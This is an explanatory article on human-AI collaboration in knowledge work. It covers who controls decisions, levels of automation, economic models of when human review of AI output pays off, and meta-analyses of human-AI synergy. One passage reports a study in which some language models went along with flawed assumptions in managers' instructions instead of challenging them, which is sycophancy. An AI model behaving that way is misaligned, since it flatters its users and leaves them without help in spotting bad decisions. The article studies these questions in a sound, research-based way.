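# Human-AI collaboration in knowledge work: the evidence on who controls decisions

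## What "control of a decision" means when people work with AI

Human-AI collaboration in knowledge work means that people whose paid work mainly produces analysis, text, designs, code or decisions do part of that work with AI. This is now mostly generative AI, chiefly large language models, which produces text, images, code or analysis on request. Some of these systems run as AI agents, which carry out several steps and take actions, such as running code, on their own. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, cites OECD figures showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% did in 2025.

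Employers usually say that a person remains in charge, but Bader's examples show that this phrase is ambiguous. In one, a procurement director approves a supplier from a list that an AI has ranked. The director has formal authority, the right to approve or reject a decision, but may not have real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, because the system had already chosen which supplier to put first. Economists first drew this distinction for managers and their subordinates. The World Economic Forum piece doesn't measure how often this happens. To measure it, a researcher first has to define control, and people have done so in several ways since 1960.

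### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree, for example, relies on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way. Human-AI symbiosis still roughly means a lasting division of labour in which person and machine each do what they do better.

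Licklider logged his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 to find out what the machine should take over. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He hunted for information, plotted graphs, and once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, after which he needed only seconds to see the answer. He admitted that this sample of one was inadequate, but the division of labour he proposed follows from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work in between, and might also make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action where there was enough basis for statistical analysis.

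Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", but he expected machines eventually to outdo the brain at most of what it does. He wrote that the interim might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. He also distinguished symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", systems that their designers had meant to automate completely and in which people did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. An employee who approves AI output all day could be working in either kind of system, since approving looks the same in both.

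He also saw a measurement problem. If the person and the computer both find relevant precedents, and the computer then recommends what the person was already inclined to do, nobody can say afterwards whose contribution determined the decision.

### Jarrahi's three kinds of difficulty

*Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2018) applies Licklider's idea to decisions in organisations. Its author, Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, argues that three things make these decisions hard, and matches each to the human or the AI, whichever is better equipped to handle it.

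**Complexity** means that a decision involves many variables, as when a retailer decides how much of each of ten thousand products to send to each of two hundred shops. Jarrahi assigns complexity to AI, which can process far more data than a person can, though people still choose where the data come from.

**Uncertainty** means that the decision-maker cannot predict the results of a decision well. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) names two sources of it: missing information about the problem or the available actions, and a poor understanding of how actions lead to results. *An Unexpected Colleague* (LaFaro, 2024), a profile of Jarrahi written for his university, gives the example of a company choosing between two investors. A start-up has less money but would leave the company free to pursue new ideas, while an established corporation would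 pay more and has firm plans for the next three years. Jarrahi gives people the leading role here. AI can set out the pros and cons from the data, and the owners meet the people and judge how the relationship would go.

**Equivocality** means that the people involved interpret the situation differently and cannot agree on what to do. The head of sales, the company lawyer and the chief engineer may all accept that a product must be "ready" by March but mean different things by the word. More data will not settle this disagreement, so somebody has to negotiate. Jarrahi assigns equivocality to people even more firmly than uncertainty, and limits AI to analysing the parties' views and suggesting interpretations.

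Jarrahi bases the scheme on the comparative strengths of people and machines, and ran no experiment to test it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes an earlier version of this approach, a list of what people do better and what machines do better. A committee of the US National Research Council drew it up in 1951, before the design of a national air traffic control system. Critics objected that such lists show engineers where to replace people with machines and give them a possibly mistaken justification for doing so. The same objection applies to Jarrahi's division. If people are given uncertainty and equivocality only because machines handle them badly, the case for leaving them to people weakens as machines improve.

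That line has already moved somewhat. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave 30 ambiguous business scenarios to four language models from 2025. The models looked for the ambiguities, human experts resolved them, and the models then gave their advice. An automated scoring system, which people had validated, rated the advice higher after the clarifications, most of all for keeping to the stated constraints. So AI can detect at least some of the ambiguity in a problem. People supplied the missing meaning, but the study was designed that way, so it cannot show that only people could have done it. The researchers also gave the models instructions based on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions and others went along with them, which is known as sycophancy. A manager whose model goes along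 with flawed assumptions still controls the decision in one sense, but gets no help from the model in noticing that the decision is bad.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had meanwhile been grading ways of dividing work between people and machines by who decides. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases a later wording of the scale, which Cummings reproduces, and applies each level to a procurement manager.

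| Level | What the computer does | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Finds, compares and orders from suppliers unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses among all the suppliers |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Takes the suggestion or looks elsewhere |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Clicks "approve" |
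| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Objects before the deadline or lets the order go |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reads a notice of the order |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never hear of the order |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Has no part |

Cummings observes that the scale mainly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less how person and computer work together. Below level 6, nothing goes ahead without the manager's decision, but a manager who picks from every supplier at level 2 has far more influence than one who clicks "approve" at level 5. Ranked lists are hard to place on the scale. A ranking of every eligible supplier strictly belongs at level 2, but a manager who only ever reads the top line is working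 at level 4 or 5.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In the procurement case, the AI collects the bids and company records, scores every supplier on price, delivery and risk, and puts one at the top as the default. The manager's signature then releases the order.

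The manager here controls the last stage but may have lost control of the other three, because each stage works on what the previous one passes along. If the search missed a good supplier, careful review at signing will not bring it back. If the scoring gave price twice the weight of reliability, the ranking reflects that judgment, and the manager may not know that anyone made it. To choose independently, the manager would have to reopen the bids and compare them again, which is the work the AI was bought to save. The World Economic Forum piece describes how deference becomes routine when the recommendation is clear and the deadline is close.

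A person can hand over a stage of a decision and still control the decision, and the last stage, execution, may matter least. Cummings cites the airliner that landed in the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed. The aircraft's computers took over part of the execution, trimming the plane and working out the ideal glide speed, but few people would say they were in charge, because the captain had judged the situation and chosen the river.

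A person can also exert control before the first stage by setting the criteria. A manager who decides that reliability matters more than price has shaped the list without reading any bids. The four stages don't clearly include setting criteria, though Licklider put it near the top of the tasks he gave to people.

Other workflows keep the person's analysis independent of the AI's. In *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, an essay for the technology services company Kyndryl, Jarrahi points to a Swedish breast-screening trial in which two radiologists and an AI system read the same images without seeing one another's judgments. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a discussion. Jarrahi objects to the usual phrase "human in the loop" because it casts people as reviewers, approvers or handlers of exceptions, who come in only at the end of the process.

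### How augmentation and automation lead into each other

Levels and stages describe an arrangement at one moment, and Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that looking at one moment is misleading. They were responding to three popular business books that told companies to prefer augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the task, over automation, in which AI does the task and the person at most assigns or approves it. They reply that a company can choose between the two for one task at a given time but cannot keep them separate for long.

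The first part of the argument is that collaboration can lead to automation over time. Nobody can write down the rules for a complex task in advance, so a company has its experts work closely with the machine. The experts correct its output, throw out spurious patterns and add what they know. If this goes well, the model becomes robust enough to run without them. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to identify what predicts a candidate's later performance, and the bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At the fragrance company Symrise, master perfumers spent two years refining a system built on a database of 1.7 million fragrances, and the company then automated the generation of new formulas.

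Automation also creates new collaboration in adjacent tasks. Once Symrise's system was generating formulas, the perfumers had to enter the customer's objectives first, then choose a formula and refine it with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Changing conditions can also bring people back to an automated task. If a bank starts to need data scientists, a model trained on its existing employees will not identify them, and personnel managers have to get involved again.

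Raisch and Krakowski warn that companies that automate too eagerly lose the skills they would need to change course. Jarrahi uses the term "disaugmentation" for a related process, in which judgment and expertise erode because a company adds AI to existing work without redesigning it. This happens, for example, when junior consultants learn to polish AI output but never learn to build an argument.

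Raisch and Krakowski took their illustrative case studies from published accounts and chose them to fit a theory, so the cases show that the cycle can happen but not how often it does. They also believed that technical and social limits would keep managers involved for the foreseeable future. One reason they gave, that a machine can perform only the specific task its makers trained it for, is weaker now that a single language model drafts, analyses and writes code. Another reason, that somebody has to take responsibility for the outcome, does not depend on what the machine can do.

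A study made during JP Morgan Chase's year of joint work would have correctly recorded augmentation but missed what it was leading to, which is a problem for anyone measuring control. Raisch and Krakowski add that, as Licklider had expected, after enough rounds of mutual adjustment it becomes hard or impossible to separate the experts' influence on the model from the machine's.

### Four things that studies measure as control

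Researchers who report on "control" or "human agency" have measured at least four different things.

*Who has the final say* is a matter of formal authority. A researcher can determine this from company rules or the software's approval step.

*Whose preference changes the outcome* comes closest to real authority, and it takes a comparison to find out. Suppose many managers see the same bids from suppliers A and B, and a coin toss decides which of the two the AI ranks first. The pull of the ranking is then

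P(manager chooses A, given that the AI ranks A first) − P(manager chooses A, given that the AI ranks B first).

A result of 0 means that the ranking made no difference, and a result of 1 means that the choice always followed it. A single decision by one manager isn't enough to calculate this number, because nobody sees what the same manager would have done with the other list. A large pull doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since the ranking may have given the managers a good reason to change their minds. Deferral here means adopting the AI's preference instead of making one's own judgment.

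Oversight covers a person's checking, correcting and approving of AI output, and it is usually tested by who catches errors. This test works only when there is a right answer. For example, a manager who accepts an AI's false statement about whether a supplier's insurance has lapsed shows overreliance. But whether a low price is worth more than a long relationship is a judgment call, a decision with more than one defensible answer, in which the choice depends on the chooser's priors and values. Counting caught errors can't show who controlled a decision of this kind.

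*Who feels ownership* is a question about experience: how far people regard the decision as their own. Researchers mostly have to ask them.

Different measures of control can give sharply conflicting results for the same decision. Suppose a procurement manager needs to buy packaging and the AI ranks Supplier A first, on price. Without the AI, the manager would have picked Supplier B, because it kept delivering through a port strike. The manager notices that the AI had treated A's euro quotation as dollars, corrects the figure, sees that A is still slightly cheaper, and approves A. The manager had the final say, caught the error, and feels that the decision was their own. But if the AI had ranked B first, the manager would have approved B, so by that measure the AI's ranking determined the outcome. A study that relied on error checks and a questionnaire would have reported that the manager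 was firmly in control.

Suppose instead that the manager had told the system in advance to put delivery record above price. The AI ranks B first. The manager approves B within seconds, fails to notice that the AI has listed B's lapsed insurance as valid, and later tells a colleague that "the system picked it". The manager again has the final say, and this time the manager's preference also decided the outcome, because it was built into the criteria. But nobody caught the error, and the manager feels almost no ownership of the decision. An observer timing the approval would have called it a rubber stamp and been right about the oversight, but the choice of supplier followed the manager's priorities more closely than in the first case.

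### Co-creator or replacement: four places to look

A related question is whether AI acts as a co-creator, contributing to work that a person still shapes, or as a replacement that takes over the work. The answer depends on how much of the working world a researcher studies.

In a **conversation**, the evidence is the exchange between user and AI. The transcript can show whether a manager shaped the work, by questioning the scores, changing the weights and asking for another comparison, or appeared to hand it over, by pasting in the bids and asking for a winner. It doesn't show what the manager did with the answer afterwards.

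At the level of a **task**, such as comparing bids, the issue is whether a person still does it in any form. The same conversation can give the wrong impression of this, because a manager may delegate one calculation but do most of the comparison themselves, or chat at length about a comparison that the AI has in effect taken over. Some researchers grade tasks by how much human involvement they need, as on the Human Agency Scale.

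A **job** is a set of tasks, so AI can replace a person at one task while the job continues with a different mix of work. If AI takes over comparing bids, the procurement manager may spend the time visiting suppliers and negotiating contracts. The job may also become worse, if the remaining work is mostly giving approval.

The **payroll** shows how many people the company employs and whom it hires. The company might leave two analysts' posts in its procurement department empty because the remaining staff now get more done, even if all of them work with AI as a co-creator by any reading of their conversations. Payroll records would show that there were two fewer analysts, but not who chooses the suppliers or, without further evidence, whether AI was the reason for the empty posts.

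## Theory: when a human check adds value and when people stop checking

Companies that keep a person in charge of an AI's work usually hope that the person will catch its mistakes and keep control of its choices. Economists and decision researchers have built models of both. These models can show what has to be true for a human check to help and when a sensible person would stop checking, but they can't show how often these things happen in real offices.

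### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI answers questions that have a right answer, and a person reviews each one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

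accuracy of the pair = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The pair beats the AI alone only if this is greater than a, which simplifies to

(1 − a)c > af.

A human check adds value only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table shows this effect per 1,000 answers for a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 40% of errors (c = 0.4) and overturns 5% of correct answers (f = 0.05).

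| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 120 | 35 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 45 | 0.895 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 49.5 | 0.9445 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but review raises the weakest AI's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and lowers the strongest AI's by about 4.5. Review stops helping when the AI's accuracy reaches about 89%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the 99% accurate AI's errors would have to overturn fewer than about one in 250 of its correct answers to improve on it.

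Real reviewers can come close to these invented numbers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, analysed seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with a real AI tool, which was right 73% of the time. The published counts imply that the endoscopists corrected 42% of the AI's errors and overrode 5.5% of its correct answers. Their final diagnoses were right 80% of the time, up from 77% before they saw the AI's answer.

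Radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI corrected far more of its errors, 66%, but they also overrode 20% of its correct answers. They fixed 203 errors and introduced 249, so their final diagnoses were right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

The endoscopists achieved synergy: with AI, they did better than either people or AI alone. Campagner and colleagues prove when synergy occurs, assuming that the final decision always keeps an answer the person and the AI agree on. When the two disagree, decisions that follow the person must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that follow the AI. Three of the seven data sets showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. This fits the pattern MIT Sloan reports from pooled experiments, that combinations do best when people outperform the AI.

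Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The knee-scan counts, however, indicate that the radiologists would have done better by deferring to the AI more often. They rarely gave in when they had started out right and the AI was wrong, keeping their own answer in 202 of 223 cases. But they also kept it in 238 of the 284 cases in which they had started out wrong and the AI was right.

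The accuracy condition treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the reviewer's time. In the bottom row of the table, review would still be worthwhile if correcting one error did more good than spoiling about twelve answers did harm. That could be true if an error causes an insurance policy to lapse and a spoiled answer only leads to an unnecessary phone call. The condition also does not apply to judgment calls.

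The same two rates also help determine who should decide last. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, studied decisions that pass through several layers, each of which can correct errors or introduce new ones. The best order puts the layer with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors last. Suppose the invented reviewer, whose ratio is 0.4/0.05 = 8, works with a cautious checking program that corrects only 30% of errors but spoils only 1% of correct answers, a ratio of 30. If the first draft is 70% accurate, the pair reaches 84.2% with the program last and 83.1% with the person last, so the program should go last even though the person corrects more errors. A company may still want a person to have the final say, for example so that somebody is accountable, but this can reduce accuracy somewhat.

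### Errors that the person and the AI share

The value of c depends only on how well the reviewer does on the cases the AI gets wrong, not on the reviewer's overall skill. An analyst who is right 85% of the time may catch almost none of the AI's errors if both rely on the same misleading company report. As AI improves, its remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to catch, in which case c would fall and the table would be too optimistic.

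Shared errors also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a manager and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the manager only has the same information as the AI, the chance is still 80%. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping information as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two badly. In the model, a person who combines them badly can make worse decisions with AI assistance than without it.

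Replacing the person with another AI may not solve this problem, because the errors of AI agents may be more correlated than those of people (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025).

### Paying someone to look for rare errors

So far the reviewer has checked every item with the same care, however rarely the AI was wrong. But checking takes effort. If checking one item costs the worker k in time and attention, and the worker earns a bonus b for each error caught, then checking pays only if

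b ≥ k / ((1 − a)c).

Let k be $2 and c again be 0.4. At an accuracy of 0.9, a worker catches one error for every 25 items checked, so the bonus must be at least $50. At 0.99, the worker catches one for every 250 items, and the minimum bonus rises to $500.

The employer's expected payment is $2 an item in both cases, because the bonus is paid less often as it grows. The expected payment is much higher if the employer can see only whether the final answer is right, and pays for that. Checking still raises the chance of a correct answer by only (1 − a)c, so the payment per correct answer also has to be $50 or $500. But the worker now collects it on nearly every item, mostly for answers that the AI got right anyway. Ignoring correct answers that the worker wrongly overturns, the employer would pay about $47 an item at an accuracy of 0.9 and $497 at 0.99, for $2 worth of checking.

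Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, made this argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). They model an organisation that pays a person to oversee an AI whose errors are costly but increasingly rare. A rational worker can do almost nothing and still be paid, because the AI is usually right. To prevent this, the organisation must offer payments that grow in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, even when oversight would give the best results, a rational company might instead delay adopting the AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua had built a related model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse combined results.

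Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers and the worker doesn't mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules based only on accuracy also require payments that grow without limit, but the proven minimum is much lower. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, 1/p grows tenfold but its logarithm only doubles.

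Their remedy is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small, known share of items and pay a bonus for each planted error that the worker corrects. If 5% of the items in the earlier illustration contain a planted error, a bonus of $100 is enough, however accurate the AI is otherwise. Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations with survey and protein data, in which they assumed how workers would respond to pay. The remedy also depends on workers being unable to spot a planted error without checking the answer.

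Predictable errors help too. An AI might be 99% accurate overall but make all its mistakes in a tenth of the items, which the worker can recognise. Its accuracy on those items would be 90%, so a $50 bonus would be enough to make them worth checking, and the worker could skip the rest. Knowledge at Wharton similarly advises companies to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

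These models leave out several reasons why people check. Yin and colleagues rule out negative payments, so a worker who misses an error loses only a bonus. A lawyer who files an invented citation may lose clients or a licence. If the lawyer expects a missed error to cost $5,000, checking prevents an expected loss of $20 per item at an accuracy of 0.99, which justifies the $2 of effort even without a bonus. At 0.9999, the expected saving is only 20 cents. Concern for reputation can therefore keep people checking for longer, but a purely calculating reviewer would still stop once the AI was reliable enough. Professional pride might not fade in the same way, because reviewers may take pride in the checking itself. Concern for reputation could also do harm if reviewers overturn correct answers to prove they are needed.

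Workers also have to know how often the AI is wrong. Yin and colleagues assume they do, but *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses workers who misjudge the AI's capability and adjust their effort to match that misjudgment. In the bonus calculation, a worker who believes a 90% accurate AI is 99% accurate would want $500 to check it, when $50 should be enough.

Finally, skill may fade when people stop using it, which would lower c. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people learn by working through the AI's failures and lose skill on cases that they leave to it. The share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

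γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate at which skill erodes. If φ and γ are equal, this share rises from 91% to 99% as the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the same change in the failure rate raises the required share only from about 65% to 66%. *The Institutional Window* notes that the paradox holds whenever people learn less from a correct answer than from a failure, but in this case the effect is too small to matter much.

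### Why a superior follows the proposer

Long before AI, managers approved proposals they had not fully examined. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explained why this can be rational. In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be very harmful. The subordinate investigates and recommends a project. The superior can investigate too, though this takes effort, and can always overrule the subordinate.

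If the superior learns what each project is worth, she picks the one she prefers and has real as well as formal authority. If she learns nothing, she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing another project blindly could be disastrous and choosing none would earn nothing. The subordinate's favourite may not be the project she would have picked, but it is worth something to her because their interests partly agree. In that case, the subordinate has real authority without the formal right to decide.

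The procurement manager from the earlier examples faces a similar choice. Suppose the best supplier would save the company $100,000, and the AI's top choice saves 70% of that on average. Approving the AI's choice unread would then save an average of $70,000. A full investigation would add $30,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If the AI's choices were worth 99% of the best, investigating would add only $1,000. The manager is therefore right to give less scrutiny and more real authority to an AI whose priorities are closer to the company's.

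Overload and urgency both reduce checking. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must act before a product becomes obsolete investigates only briefly. If her interests and a subordinate's agree closely enough, she may approve his proposals without looking at them. But a superior who rarely overrules subordinates may still be in control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberately intervening only in important matters. They also warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect the superior to reject. An AI that goes along with its user's views could produce an equally misleading record of agreement.

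A superior who knows little can still have some power. In the model, she rubber-stamps every proposal because she would rather have the subordinate's project than none. But if one of the plausible projects would cause a loss, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. Similarly, the procurement manager could demand a valid insurance certificate without comparing all the bids again.

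Part of the theory fits AI poorly. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that subordinates show more initiative when nobody can overrule them, but having a suggestion rejected doesn't make software put in less effort. In their model, a subordinate who has learned nothing also prefers to admit it, but Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, stress that generative AI produces wrong answers that look authoritative. If a confident recommendation may be a guess, following it is riskier than in the original model, and the manager needs another way to tell when the AI has good information.

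### Giving the decision to a person or to an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether an employer should let an employee or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices fit the employer's interests better. The employee can find information that would improve the decision, but this takes effort, and the employee has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide anyway.

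When the employer needs that effort, it has more reason to give the employee authority, even though the employee may sometimes choose for private reasons. The employer may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or accept a biased AI. Bastani and Cachon also find that a company might prefer a less reliable AI, but in their setting the worker's job is to catch the AI's errors, whereas here the employee contributes their own information.

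The argument depends on the employee caring about which option wins. Authority motivates a product manager who wants a particular design to succeed, but it probably does little for a temporary worker who is indifferent between two suppliers. The argument also weakens if the AI can gather the same information itself. Even with formal authority, the employee may not put in the effort the company hoped for, because Aghion and Tirole's reasoning applies to the employee as well. An employee who finds the AI's recommendation good enough can approve it and save the trouble of investigating.

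### Designing an organisation around checking

Xu and colleagues assume that a company already requires workers to check AI output, and ask whom it should hire. The company has junior workers, who do the easier tasks, and experts, who know everything and help with the rest. More knowledgeable junior workers cost more but consult the experts less often. When AI takes over the easiest tasks, it gets a fraction h of them wrong. Workers must check every result and redo the wrong ones, so they need to know enough to do those tasks themselves.

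Let r be the share of tasks that the AI performs, and t_v and t_r the time it takes to check a task and to redo one, where doing a task by hand takes 1. The company then needs

(1 − r) + (t_v + h·t_r)r

units of worker time for each unit of work. If, for illustration, the AI does half the tasks and gets 10% of them wrong, checking takes 0.5 and redoing takes 0.8, the total is 0.79. The company needs 21% fewer junior workers, but it wants more knowledgeable ones. Each worker now supports more output, so it pays to hire people who rarely need an expert.

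The result reverses if AI augments the junior workers instead. AI then extends the range of problems they can solve, so the company can hire people who know less. Giving AI to the experts also lowers the knowledge required of juniors, whether the AI answers their questions or helps the experts answer faster. In all these arrangements, the number of workers per expert first falls as AI becomes more capable and later rises. A company that dismisses its senior staff early might therefore lose them when it needs them most.

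To make these predictions, Xu and colleagues assume that qualified workers always carry out the required checks and catch every error, so the AI's mistakes take up time but never reach a customer. In the terms used above, c is 1, f is 0 and nobody loses concentration. The incentive models give reason to doubt this assumption. If workers caught only 40% of the errors, 6% of the AI's tasks in the illustration would reach customers with errors. The company would have to pay for better checking, give the AI fewer tasks or accept the losses, and the staffing that Xu and colleagues recommend might no longer be the cheapest.

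Another assumption in the model is that the company can always hire people with exactly the knowledge it wants. This is reasonable for one firm over a few years, but many people gain such knowledge by doing the easier tasks first. If most firms automated those tasks, workers who could check the AI might become scarce and expensive.

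## Pooled experiments: how people with AI compare with either alone

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people or AI alone, with conflicting results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. The same researchers pooled 451 more, all on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

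### What a meta-analysis measures

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average and gives more weight to the more precise results. The experiments need a common scale first, because one may count correct diagnoses while another times programmers. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

g ≈ (average score with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

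The full formula also corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose analysts answer 60% of questions correctly alone and 70% with an AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The gain over humans alone is then g = 0.5. But if the AI alone answers 76% correctly, the difference between the assisted analysts and the AI is g = −0.3, and their employer would get more correct answers by using the AI alone.

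Tests for synergy compare people working with AI against whichever of the two scores better alone. They slightly underestimate synergy when the two scores are close, because the higher measured score is usually higher partly by luck.

### The 2024 analysis

The 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used non-generative AI, such as image classifiers. Many tested several conditions, so they supplied 370 effects, each comparing the scores of people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64) but lower than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

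Results varied greatly around the average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, about four in ten would still be positive. So the result means only that combining a person with an AI doesn't reliably produce synergy, not that synergy is rare.

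The result depended a lot on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination outperformed both in the 121 effects where people were better (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone in the 249 where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the pool varied the task while keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy of 73% the same. People sorting bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone.

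Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel review and bird results are consistent with this. Someone who copied the AI's verdict on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and judged the rest as usual would also score 69%, so people could reach that score without any skill at telling good advice from bad. They would need some of that skill to score 90% on the birds, because no random mixture of 73% and 81% can reach 90%.

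The type of task also mattered. The combination did worse than the better partner alone in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27), and better in creation tasks, where they wrote or made something (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their average was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that creative work often combines an idea, which people may supply better, with much routine work that AI can do.

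The losses may also have been temporary. The average effect was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the analysis shows no overall effect for 2022 and 2023.

### Generative AI in the 2026 analysis

The newer experiments don't continue that trend. The two analyses share almost no studies, yet their averages are similar.

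| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over humans alone | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Result against the better partner | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The true gain may be smaller, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

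The loss against the better partner is based on much less evidence, just 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight that didn't fit the overall pattern, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

More than nine in ten of the effects come from comparisons that never tested the AI alone, so they can show that AI helped people, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommended randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

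*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its experiments lag behind the newest models. If the 2024 pattern holds, better models would make synergy harder to achieve, because AI alone would outperform people alone on more tasks.

The researchers also looked for moderators, meaning features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

- **Relative strength.** AI improved people's performance much more when it was better than they were at the task (p = 0.007).
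- **Task type.** The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks. In creation tasks the two performed more alike.
- **Explanations.** People gained more when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). In the 2024 analysis, explanations had made no significant difference.
- **Division of labour.** Giving people and AI different parts of the work went with larger gains over humans alone (p = 0.005) and better results against the better partner (p = 0.031).

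These results are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, though the features overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests. If twenty features made no difference, about one would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so the link between division of labour and synergy is a hypothesis that needs further testing.

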